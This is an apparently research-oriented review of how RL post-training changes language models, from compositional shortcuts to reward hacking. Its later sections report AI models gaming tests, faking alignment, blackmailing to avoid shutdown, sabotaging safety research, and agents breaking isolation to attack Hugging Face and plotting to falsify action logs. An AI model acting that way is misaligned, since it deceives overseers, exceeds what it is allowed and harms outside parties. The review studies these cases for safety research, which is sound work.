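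However, the experiment began with a large pretrained language model, whose training text surely included many examples of one operation applied to the result of another. RL may have amplified a general tendency to compose functions that the model had learned from ordinary text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* and avoid the problem by pretraining their own small model on an artificial language.

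Their language has 20 symbols and a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a longer string. If the rules allow *c* to become *ae* and *a* to become *bc*, the model can work backwards, contracting *bae* to *bc* and then to *a*. During pretraining, the model saw random sequences of single expansions and contractions. During RL, it received a long string and had to contract it to one symbol. The reward was 1 if the output had the right format and ended in the right symbol, even if the steps in between broke the rules, and 0 otherwise.

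The researchers limited each solution to 256 tokens and made many of the problems too long to solve one contraction at a time, so the model had to find shortcuts. A valid shortcut might replace *bae* with *a* in one step, or make two unrelated contractions at once. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check whether each step the model wrote was valid.

On 80 test problems, the pretrained model solved 17.5% when it had 1,024 attempts at each, and it solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Its early successes relied mostly on single contractions. Shortcuts that merged a sequence of contractions became more common after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single contractions. By the end of training, the model had already used most of its shortcuts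 at earlier checkpoints, so its success did not depend on finding a new shortcut by luck each time.

The score of zero at the hardest levels comes partly from the 256-token limit. A model that can contract strings one step at a time might solve many of the same problems with a higher limit. RL taught the model to compress a procedure, which is a new combination in the sense described above, but this is not evidence that the model could not solve the underlying problems before RL.

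### Why successes alone were not enough

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which samples responses from the model, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while RL kept improving, especially on the hardest problems. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning tried plenty of shortcuts, but many broke the rules.

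The difference follows from how GRPO uses failures. For a group of responses to the same problem, its push towards any feature of a response is proportional to

share of correct responses with the feature − share of incorrect responses with the feature

Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two correct responses (50%) and five of the six failures (83%). GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it is more common among the failures. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the two correct responses and trains the model to copy the whole of each one, including the shortcut. Penalising mistakes seems to be what allows RL to keep a good shortcut and drop a bad one here, although it made little difference in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments on forgetting.

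The model still needed to have seen several contractions in a row during pretraining before RL could teach it to merge them. The researchers varied how often one contraction followed another in the pretraining data, and when this was rare, RL never reliably produced shortcuts. RL also failed when they kept contractions as common overall as in a successful version but scattered them among expansions.

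The team then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. They replaced the usual names for logical operations with meaningless tokens and used SFT to teach the model to remove one operation at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut.

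The model also used a shortcut that neither the examples nor the RL problems had required. "Y or Y, but not both" is always false, so "X, or else (Y or Y, but not both)" simplifies to X. The RL model correctly used this shortcut in seven of the nine test circuits where the researchers looked for it, whereas its starting model never used a shortcut it had not been shown. Pretraining had almost certainly exposed Qwen3-4B to Boolean algebra, and the made-up symbols hide that knowledge without removing it. SFT on single steps may also have made shortcuts rarer than in the original model, which would make RL's contribution look larger.

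### Chess models with a known training history

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study pretraining, SFT and RL in sequence. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in games people had played on the website Lichess. SFT then taught the models to write out several possible continuations, using only chess moves, before choosing a move. A pretrained model generated these continuations, so they stayed close to the play the models had already learned. In RL, a model received a reward of 1 if it played every move of a puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise.

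On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the model more likely to play correct moves that it already preferred. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes led the model to play correct moves that it had almost never played before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. This helps explain why accuracy improved less consistently with 16 attempts than with one. Single-attempt accuracy rose throughout RL training. Accuracy with 16 attempts rose in the smallest of the four models that the researchers tracked closely, but stayed nearly flat in the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly.

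An average score can therefore hide new behaviour. If RL enables a model to solve ten hard puzzles that it used to fail in 16 attempts, but makes it fail ten others that it used to solve, pass@16 does not change. Examining the model's individual moves reveals the difference.

The gains still depended heavily on pretraining. A model's loss on human games predicted how well it would play after a given amount of RL, and models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The best share of computation to use for RL grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a chess model with 20 million parameters.

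A move that is new to the model may be familiar to people. Lichess publishes its puzzles for people to solve, so a model that learns a move it almost never played before could be catching up with strong players. In that case, RL would take the model further from its base model but closer to how some humans play.

### Longer training and curricula

Evidence from full-size language models is harder to interpret, because nobody outside the companies that built them knows exactly what text they were trained on. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that RL needs more time than most experiments allow. They trained a model on a broad mixture of tasks and periodically reset the reference model. They report that after prolonged training, the model could solve some problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

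Wu and colleagues' later test of ProRL's second version only partly supports this, because the model gained some solutions but lost more. According to Shen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found mixed results, with sudden jumps in success on some problems and complete failure on others.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, researchers tried to obtain the gains more reliably by choosing problems at the edge of what the model can do. In each of three rounds, they sampled the model up to 256 times on every training problem to find the ones it solved rarely or not at all. They fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, then ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen to be difficult but not impossible for the model.

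The method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and three sets of mathematics problems. Before training, the five models left a total of 538 problems unsolved. After training, they solved 226 of those but failed 38 that they had solved before.

Each round begins with a teacher's solutions, so this result does not show what RL can do by itself. Distillation can widen coverage without RL, and the paper does not compare its method with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone. But a few dozen examples are very little data, so it would be surprising if they produced the whole improvement without RL to generalize what they taught.

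Ordinary RLVR on the same models lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, but some individual results rose or fell much more. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% without a teacher, a slightly larger gain than it made with the curriculum. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73.6% to 55.4%.

Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH500 in one attempt. A limit on response length or a problem with answer formats could produce a score like that. If so, RL might have taught the model to finish or correctly format solutions it could already find.

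### A search agent that improves with practice

Most tests of coverage have a model attempt each problem in a single response. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, instead trained an agent that searches a collection of documents over many steps. Training started from GLM 4.5 Air, which had already been through broad post-training, so the comparison measures change from an assistant rather than from a model that only imitates human text.

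On one task, the agent wrote reports that combined evidence from biomedical papers. The researchers scored each report by how many of the expected facts it contained. After three rounds of RL, the agent's average score on a single attempt rose from 66 to 85, which equalled the starting model's best score in eight attempts. The trained agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in sixteen.

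The paper describes this as solving problems in two attempts that the starting model cannot solve in sixteen. This slightly overstates the result, because the reports receive graded scores and the curves show averages over questions. Sixteen is also a small number of attempts, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed dozens or hundreds to catch up.

Researchers also compared a related agent's answers to individual questions before and after RL. They trained it on questions about people and things that match several clues, after removing those that the starting model always answered correctly and those it failed in all 16 attempts. After RL, the agent correctly answered 37.2% of the previously failed questions at least once, although it had not trained on any of them. Chance could explain some of these gains, because a model that answers a question correctly 4% of the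 time has a 52% chance of failing 16 times in a row and a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 attempts.

The researchers also found out where much of the improvement came from. On long searches, the agent has to summarise what it has found so far to make room for more, and RL trained this skill along with searching. By using one model to search and another to summarise, the team could measure each part separately:

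| Model that searches | Model that summarises | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 44% |
| RL-trained | Starting model | 46% |
| Starting model | RL-trained | 54% |
| RL-trained | RL-trained | 57% |

Better summaries alone accounted for 10 of the 13 points gained. The starting model could already write summaries, so RL improved an existing skill. But the agent may summarise several times during a search, and losing a fact early can ruin the rest of the search. Small improvements at each step can therefore make long searches succeed, as in the ten-step example. RL also shortened the average search from 51 steps to 36 on questions that the starting model had always answered correctly.

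### Partial credit for rare behaviour

In the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, RL with a pass-or-fail reward succeeded with a model that began at 3.5%, after 40 steps without visible progress. It did much less for a different model that began at about 0.5%.

Because those were two different models, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the starting probability, so the researchers also changed that probability within each model. After fine-tuning raised the weaker model's rate of producing the quotation from 0.5% to 14%, RL with the same reward raised it to 98.7%. After the stronger model was trained to avoid the quotation, it never produced it in 10,000 samples, and RL could not bring the quotation back. These results support the view that pass-or-fail RL depends on what the model already produces.

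They ran a similar experiment with a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so every solution lies on one of two lines. One line contains 67 suitable pairs and the other contains 51. Both include (0, 0), so there are 117 distinct pairs. A model can do much of this correctly and still give the wrong total.

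Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. RL with a pass-or-fail reward raised this only to 10.2%, although a model with a slightly lower starting rate learned the film quotation almost perfectly. Whether a low starting rate is enough can therefore depend on the task. When the researchers gave partial credit for reaching any of five parts of a correct solution, success rose to 92.2%. The trained model combined pieces of its earlier attempts into valid solutions that differed from the reference solution.

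Clay and colleagues show convincingly that partial credit makes rare behaviour much easier to learn, but they provide less evidence about behaviour that is absent from thousands of samples. Their successes do not quite establish their conclusion that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. The starting model solved the AIME problem at a rate of 3.9%, which gave it a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so the problem would already have counted as solved under pass@128. The model that learned the quotation through partial credit also had a 99% chance, before that training, of producing it at least once in 1,000 samples. Where training had driven the AIME success rate to zero, partial credit raised the average reward to about 0.6 but never produced a correct final answer.

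A second language model gave partial credit by judging the work against a known solution. A reward built this way carries information about how people solve the problem, whereas a reward for the final answer leaves the method open.

### A proof of the base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that partial credit can greatly reduce the number of attempts RL needs in a simplified setting. The model must produce one correct sequence of N tokens, with k choices for each token. Without partial credit, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, where α is the probability the model initially gives the correct sequence. For a model that guesses at random, α is 1/k^N, so the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

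With ten choices for each of ten tokens, a random guesser would need about 10 billion attempts on average to find the answer. If a checker confirmed each token as the model wrote it, the model would need about ten guesses per token, or about 100 in total. The proof shows that rewards for each step can remove this exponential growth in the number of attempts, while rewards for the whole answer cannot in the worst case. Pretraining helps by raising α, but the exponential growth remains on problems where the pretrained model does no better than chance.

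The proof assumes that training changes only the model's final layer and that every problem has exactly one acceptable response. Real problems usually have many correct solutions, and a network can change how it represents a problem as it learns. Practice on one problem can also improve the steps that another needs, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The barrier is thus a worst-case result, and a language model with useful partial skills may get past it. It still explains why RL with pass-or-fail rewards often stalls on problems that a model never solves.

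### RL without human examples

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows that RL does not always need to start from human examples. The earlier AlphaGo began by imitating human games of Go, but AlphaZero began with random play, learned only by playing against itself, and became stronger than AlphaGo. Its strategies could not have come from imitation, because it had seen no human games.

Self-play avoids the problem of missing rewards because one side earns a reward whenever a game has a winner, however badly both played, and the opponent improves along with the player. A language model that wrote tokens at random would almost never earn a reward on a mathematics problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10^50. Shen and colleagues consider learning from experience alone impractical for language models at present, for much the same reason.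 Language models therefore begin RL from an imitation of human text, and the strategies they discover have to build on steps they can already take.

### When each result appears

Qu argues that whether RL teaches a model anything new depends on the starting model. He proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each step when someone sets that step up for it.

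If a model does well on both measures, RL has successes to reinforce and mostly makes them more common. Much of the evidence for reweighting comes from models like this, which could already solve most of the test problems in a few hundred attempts. Narrow training data and long repetition make coverage more likely to shrink too.

If a model can perform the steps of a solution but rarely completes one, RL can expand what it solves, provided some attempts earn a reward. Easier problems, partial credit or a few examples from a teacher can supply the missing rewards. Qu tested this with three small language models. Some models could perform each step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and RL did not improve them. A modest amount of training on complete solutions was enough to make RL work.

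That seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that practice on single steps improved performance on whole problems. The likely explanation is that success rates on single steps multiply into a success rate on the whole problem only if the model tries to chain the steps. Wang's models had probably learned to do this long before RL, whereas Qu's models lacked that skill. Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model likewise needed to see runs of contractions in pretraining before RL could teach it shortcuts.

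RL does least when the model lacks the necessary steps. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on chess puzzles, using feedback from an expert chess model, and found that their accuracy levelled off. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning written by OpenAI's o3 and repeated the RL. The models produced much fuller explanations, but their accuracy levelled off at a similar point, and Llama did worse than before. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little chess in pretraining. Shen and colleagues' models were far smaller but had been trained on billions of tokens of chess games, and RL continued to improve their play.

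Earlier post-training may also affect the outcome. According to Qu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) found that RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model could improve results at large k, while SFT followed by RL tended to narrow them. Many studies of coverage start from models that have already gone through SFT or distillation, so some of the narrowing they attribute to RL may depend on that earlier training.

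The choice of test problems also favours one result or the other. In Yue and colleagues' comparison on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, so RL could add at most seven solved problems but lose up to 23. At the two hardest levels of the artificial language, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems, so RL could only increase the number solved.

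## Reward hacking: a departure from human behaviour or a copy of it

RL strengthens any strategy that earns reward, including reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns it in a way the designers did not intend, such as getting a program through its tests without solving the problem. This behaviour grows only when a scorer rewards it, which makes it look like a departure from imitation. But people also cheat on tests and have written a great deal about doing so, and RL may be bringing out behaviour that the model first learned from them.

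### How a faulty test teaches a shortcut

Suppose a model has to write a program that adds up the prime numbers from 2 to n. It can see the tests, which check that the program returns 17, 77 and 129 for n = 10, 20 and 30. A program that calculates the sums will pass, and so will one that just looks up the three expected answers. If the person who wrote the tests had mistyped the last answer as 139, the correct program would fail and only the one that looks up the answers would pass.

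If 1% of the model's responses take the shortcut of storing the answers, about 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one such response. In a group with exactly one, GRPO gives the shortcut an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt −0.38. Groups without one provide no learning signal, because all eight responses fail. Every update from this problem therefore favours the shortcut. Once the model takes it 10% of the time, 57% of groups include it, and its probability rises faster. Raising that probability from 1% to 99% could take as little as 4.5 nats of KL divergence. A KL penalty with β = 0.02 would subtract only 0.09 for that change, which is little compared with a reward of 1.

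Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built a training environment on this principle. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests incorrect, and trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on them with GRPO. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it hacked in nearly 100% of its responses by the end of training, which lasted only 24 steps. The prompt included hints about two ways to pass the tests, so the experiment is better evidence of the effects of hacking than of how often a model would discover a hack by itself. Real post-training tasks also have imperfect rewards, for which Jose and Stastny cite Baker and colleagues' *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025).

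### Two explanations and what they predict

One explanation is that hacking is shaped by reward and not copied from humans. The policy tried many things, and those that were rewarded became more common. A chess program that learns by playing against itself acquires its style in the same way. If so, hacking should spread to other situations that are scored, and it should depend on the details of the scoring. It should not make a model more willing to hurt people when hurting them brings no reward. Telling the model during training that hacking is allowed should also make no difference, because the reward stays the same.

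The other explanation is that RL has selected a cheating character that the model had already learned to imitate in pretraining. The pretraining text includes students who copy, contractors who cut corners and officials who falsify records, and it also shows what else such people tend to do. If this explanation is right, a model that learns to cheat on tests should also become more likely to lie, cover its tracks and harm people who get in its way. How far the change spreads should depend on what the shortcut implies about the character of someone who takes it.

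Both explanations require the model to produce the hack before RL can strengthen it, so finding the shortcut in the base model's samples doesn't favour either one. Deception is also weak evidence for either, since a model that pursued only reward could benefit from lying about its goals or disabling a monitor. The best tests involve misbehaviour that would earn no reward and is linked to cheating only because the same sort of person might do both.

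### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI, describes his team's original experiment in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or praised Nazis. Training on secure code did not produce this effect.

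Evans thinks a broadly bad assistant fits such data more easily than one that is malicious about Python but ethical about everything else, because hardly anyone in the pretraining text is like that. He adds that this isn't a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific habits. Marks and colleagues point to some evidence from other researchers, who found a feature in GPT-4o's internal states that strengthened emergent misalignment when they turned it up and weakened it when they turned it down. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

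The insecure-code experiment used SFT, not RL. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learned to cheat through RL would change in the same way. They trained a Claude model in programming environments like those Anthropic uses for its products, and some of these environments had loopholes. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be better aligned with their developers' wishes than they were.

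Evans recounts an example in which a user asked the model about its goals. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not like this, so it should give a more welcome answer. It then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. The reward explanation would lead us to expect a desire for reward itself, but the sabotage is harder to explain that way, because the programming rewards did not favour damaging safety research.

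Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread with Llama. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, eight of them from simulated conversations in which another AI system probed the model. In the ninth, the model works for a trading firm whose board will expand its AI trading programme if one more human portfolio manager breaks financial rules, and the model can fabricate the violation. In the tenth, it can use blackmail to stop the company from introducing a system that would detect misaligned AI. The average rose as the model began to hack. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, and models trained on versions of the problems without the loopholes also scored lower.

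Reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour less reliably in other models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic study with two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty (from 0 to 0.02). Wider misbehaviour followed only sometimes, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost none.

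One evaluation also accounted for much of the increase. After learning about the hacks from synthetic documents and then undergoing RL training, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave misaligned responses 12.8% of the time on average across six evaluations. The rate was 65% in the evaluation that allowed it to frame a colleague, but between 2.5% and 5.5% in three of the others. The same model also drifted towards misbehaviour when trained without loopholes, so Golechha and colleagues are less sure how much of the misalignment came from hacking. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes another case, using only RL, in which severe misbehaviour did not follow.

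Evans suggests that a behaviour can change a model's character only if the model understands why the behaviour is bad, which would explain why weaker models changed less in his team's original experiment. His suggestion doesn't explain why Llama changed more consistently than the larger GPT-OSS-120B. A model can apparently learn hacking either as a narrow habit or as part of a broader change of character, and researchers cannot yet predict which will happen.

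### Why permission changes what the model learns

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a simple way to stop the spread. During training, they added text to the prompt presenting the hacks as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to hack, but they did not become misaligned more broadly. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that preventing the hacks and adding varied safety training also worked, but Jose and Stastny describe inoculation as the most reliable method that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested.

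The character explanation predicts this result. Marks and colleagues compare it to raising a child. Praising a child for bullying teaches the child to be a bully, but if the child is playing a bully in a school play, the same praise teaches acting. The behaviour may be much the same, but the context changes what the praise reinforces.

Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact. Suppose the model initially gives a 99% probability to the assistant being honest. Suppose also that an honest assistant would take an unauthorised shortcut 1% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time. Because a dishonest assistant is 50 times as likely to take the shortcut, seeing one raises the probability of dishonesty from 1% to 34%. A second independent shortcut raises it to 96%. If the prompt permits the shortcut, both kinds of assistant might take it 90% of the time. The shortcut is then no evidence of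 dishonesty, and the probability stays at 1% however often the model takes it.

In Jose and Stastny's version, the prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. After training with this prompt, the model hacked as much as before, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. The tests and rewards were the same in both conditions, which suggests that the two extra sentences in the prompt, and not reward alone, affected what the model learned.

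A defender of the reward explanation could reply that the prompt taught the model when to misbehave. A network can learn to behave badly when certain words are present, and an ordinary evaluation leaves those words out. Some of Evans's later experiments support this reply. According to Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, his team tried mixing in good data, correcting the model afterwards, and supplying an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. Each method made models look almost entirely aligned in standard tests, but they often misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the original training.

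In one experiment, the team trained a model on normal recipes, except that those with fish or seafood included something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Inoculation may therefore confine a bad character to certain situations instead of preventing the model from learning it. The model would still have learned that character from text, so the objection weakens the case for inoculation as protection more than it supports the reward explanation.

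Jose and Stastny provide better evidence that associations in text determine how hacking spreads to other behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama on about 19,000 synthetic documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, then trained it to hack. When asked ethical questions, the resulting model based its answers on consequences much more often than the original model did. Neither the documents nor the RL had much effect on those answers alone. The programming reward had nothing to do with ethics, so the model must have learned to connect hacking with this moral outlook from the documents.

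The same method failed to prevent misalignment when the researchers used it to present hacking as acceptable. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix loopholes. Afterwards, the model described hacking favourably, defended that opinion in debate and approved of its own hacks. But once RL had taught it to hack, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Combined misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. The documents alone raised scores on the blackmail test, but the gap remained when the researchers left that test out.

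Jose and Stastny conclude that fine-tuning on documents can create a new association but does not easily override an existing one. They presume that pretraining linked reward hacking to broader misbehaviour, and note that they fine-tuned on only 200 million tokens of documents, compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions used in pretraining. However, no one has traced the link to particular pretraining text, and Meta's post-training of the model could also have strengthened it. The result does show that a model's stated opinion of cheating is a poor predictor of how it will behave after learning to cheat.

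Inoculation also needs testing on more models. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, and the prompt that asked their models to hack produced the highest average misalignment. When a reader questioned this result, Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed that the low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made it hard to interpret. There may have been too little misalignment for inoculation to prevent.

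### Cheating by frontier models in 2026

Hacking is now common enough in leading models to disrupt attempts to measure their abilities. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy the task did not allow.

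The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

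This fits the prediction that hacking will carry over to new situations with a score to win. But METR was measuring ability and did not investigate how the habit arose. It also noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI had reported internal incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was easy to see. If future models cheated much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

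A far more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of its tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

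METR judges that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, so they did not need to steal them. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, and were looking for a way past that check. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so submitting the answers would have been enough.

It is hard to think of a close human precedent for hundreds of agents attacking a company to learn how an exam is marked when they already have the answers. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined also showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions. Their stated purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer, never the people at OpenAI. Yet they made no similar effort to hide their chains of thought, where they discussed these plans openly. METR suggests that RL might have taught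 them not to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. It adds that they might instead have learned this from a paper about the benchmark or from general knowledge.

But much of what the agents wrote to each other sounded human. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it discovered the others. They assigned tasks, argued and developed rules for sharing resources. In their reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began soon took part.

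Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, describes agents pressing each other to make these sacrifices "in a very human way". An agent that cared only about its own score should have refused, unless it had nothing to lose. Many believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and the agents recruiting them used this as an argument, so the sacrifices are less selfless than they first appear.

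RL may also have produced the cooperation. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If groups that shared information earned more reward, RL would have reinforced helping even among agents that were supposed to work alone. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. It also relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 long transcripts. The incident therefore shows strong effects of both scoring and human-like social behaviour, but not which part of training produced them.

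### Blackmail and the pretraining prior

Some of the worst behaviour in tests seems to come from the pretrained model. In 2025, Anthropic reported that in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one version, the model works for a company and learns from company emails that the executive about to decommission it is having an affair.

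Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes of this behaviour in Claude 4, then Anthropic's leading model family. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other abilities might have generalised badly. The third possibility was that safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, left the model without guidance when it acted by itself, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI systems. They now think this third cause was largely responsible.

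On their account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction would. In a similar scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the story was named Claude, and much more often when the AI had another name. In another example from Marks and colleagues, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that its goal was making paperclips. This goal is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

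Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the model's expectations directly. They trained a base model on fictional stories about AI systems that behaved well, then fine-tuned it on conversations in the ordinary way. Misbehaviour in the test scenarios fell significantly, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

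Good behaviour can also spread from a narrow source. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Fine-tuning it on a small set of conversations in which the assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma reduced the rate to about 1%. The assistant took no action in these conversations, but it explained why some choices were better than others. This resembles emergent misalignment in reverse, with a model inferring a good character from a few examples of good judgement.

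The improvements from documents and fine-tuning persisted through further RL, and behaviour kept improving during RL even in a model that had neither. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that misaligned rewards caused the blackmail. This evidence is limited because the RL used only environments intended to teach harmlessness, and RL on programming tasks with loopholes might have had a different effect. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that reward hacking.

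A model's distance from its imitation prior is therefore a poor measure of how well it behaves. In the blackmail scenarios, Claude probably misbehaved because post-training had changed it too little, and the remedy was to move it further from the expectations about AI it had learned in pretraining. Training in a programming environment with faulty tests can move a model in a different direction that makes its behaviour worse. A model can also behave badly while staying close to human text, as happened with Ziegler and colleagues' sign error.

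### A motive outside the assistant's character

The two explanations of hacking could each be right about a different part of the same model. Evans's current guess is that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in language models works through characters learned from text, not through a hidden alien agent. He thinks reward hacking may be an exception. In Qureshi's summary of his view, hacking could be a sign that training has given the model a drive for reward that remains partly separate from the assistant's character.

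On this view, RL could give a model a strong tendency to seek high scores without changing the character that answers questions and offers advice. The model might be considerate in conversation and cheat whenever it recognised a test. It would not need to resemble a dishonest person, because the tendency to cheat would not be part of the character. This could explain why GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack with little effect on its other behaviour. It fits Llama less well, because hacking changed how that model treated people, and a prompt permitting the hacking prevented much of that change.

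Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, also thinks current models are driven more by reward and graders' approval than by any long-term plan, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. He warns that a model with a lasting goal of its own could look the same as one that was only gaming a test, since both would have reason to score well. That ambiguity may matter more as companies train models on longer tasks.

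## Whether post-trained models behave and reason less like people

Cases of cheating and blackmail can show that a model acts on recognisably human motives, but not how closely its ordinary behaviour resembles people's. To study that resemblance, researchers have tested how well models predict human choices, how much their writing varies and whether people can read their reasoning. Post-trained models are less human-like than base models on many of these tests, but not all. Where researchers could separate the effects of the training stages, SFT and preference training caused most of the loss of variety in writing, while RL seems to have caused most of the drift in the language models use to reason.

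### Predicting human choices

Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a dataset of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. The tasks include gambling, memory tests, moral dilemmas and judgements about grammar. Each record is a plain-text transcript of everything one person saw and did in a session, including the instructions. In one experiment, participants press E if a word exists in English and R if it does not. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejected "seaplane".

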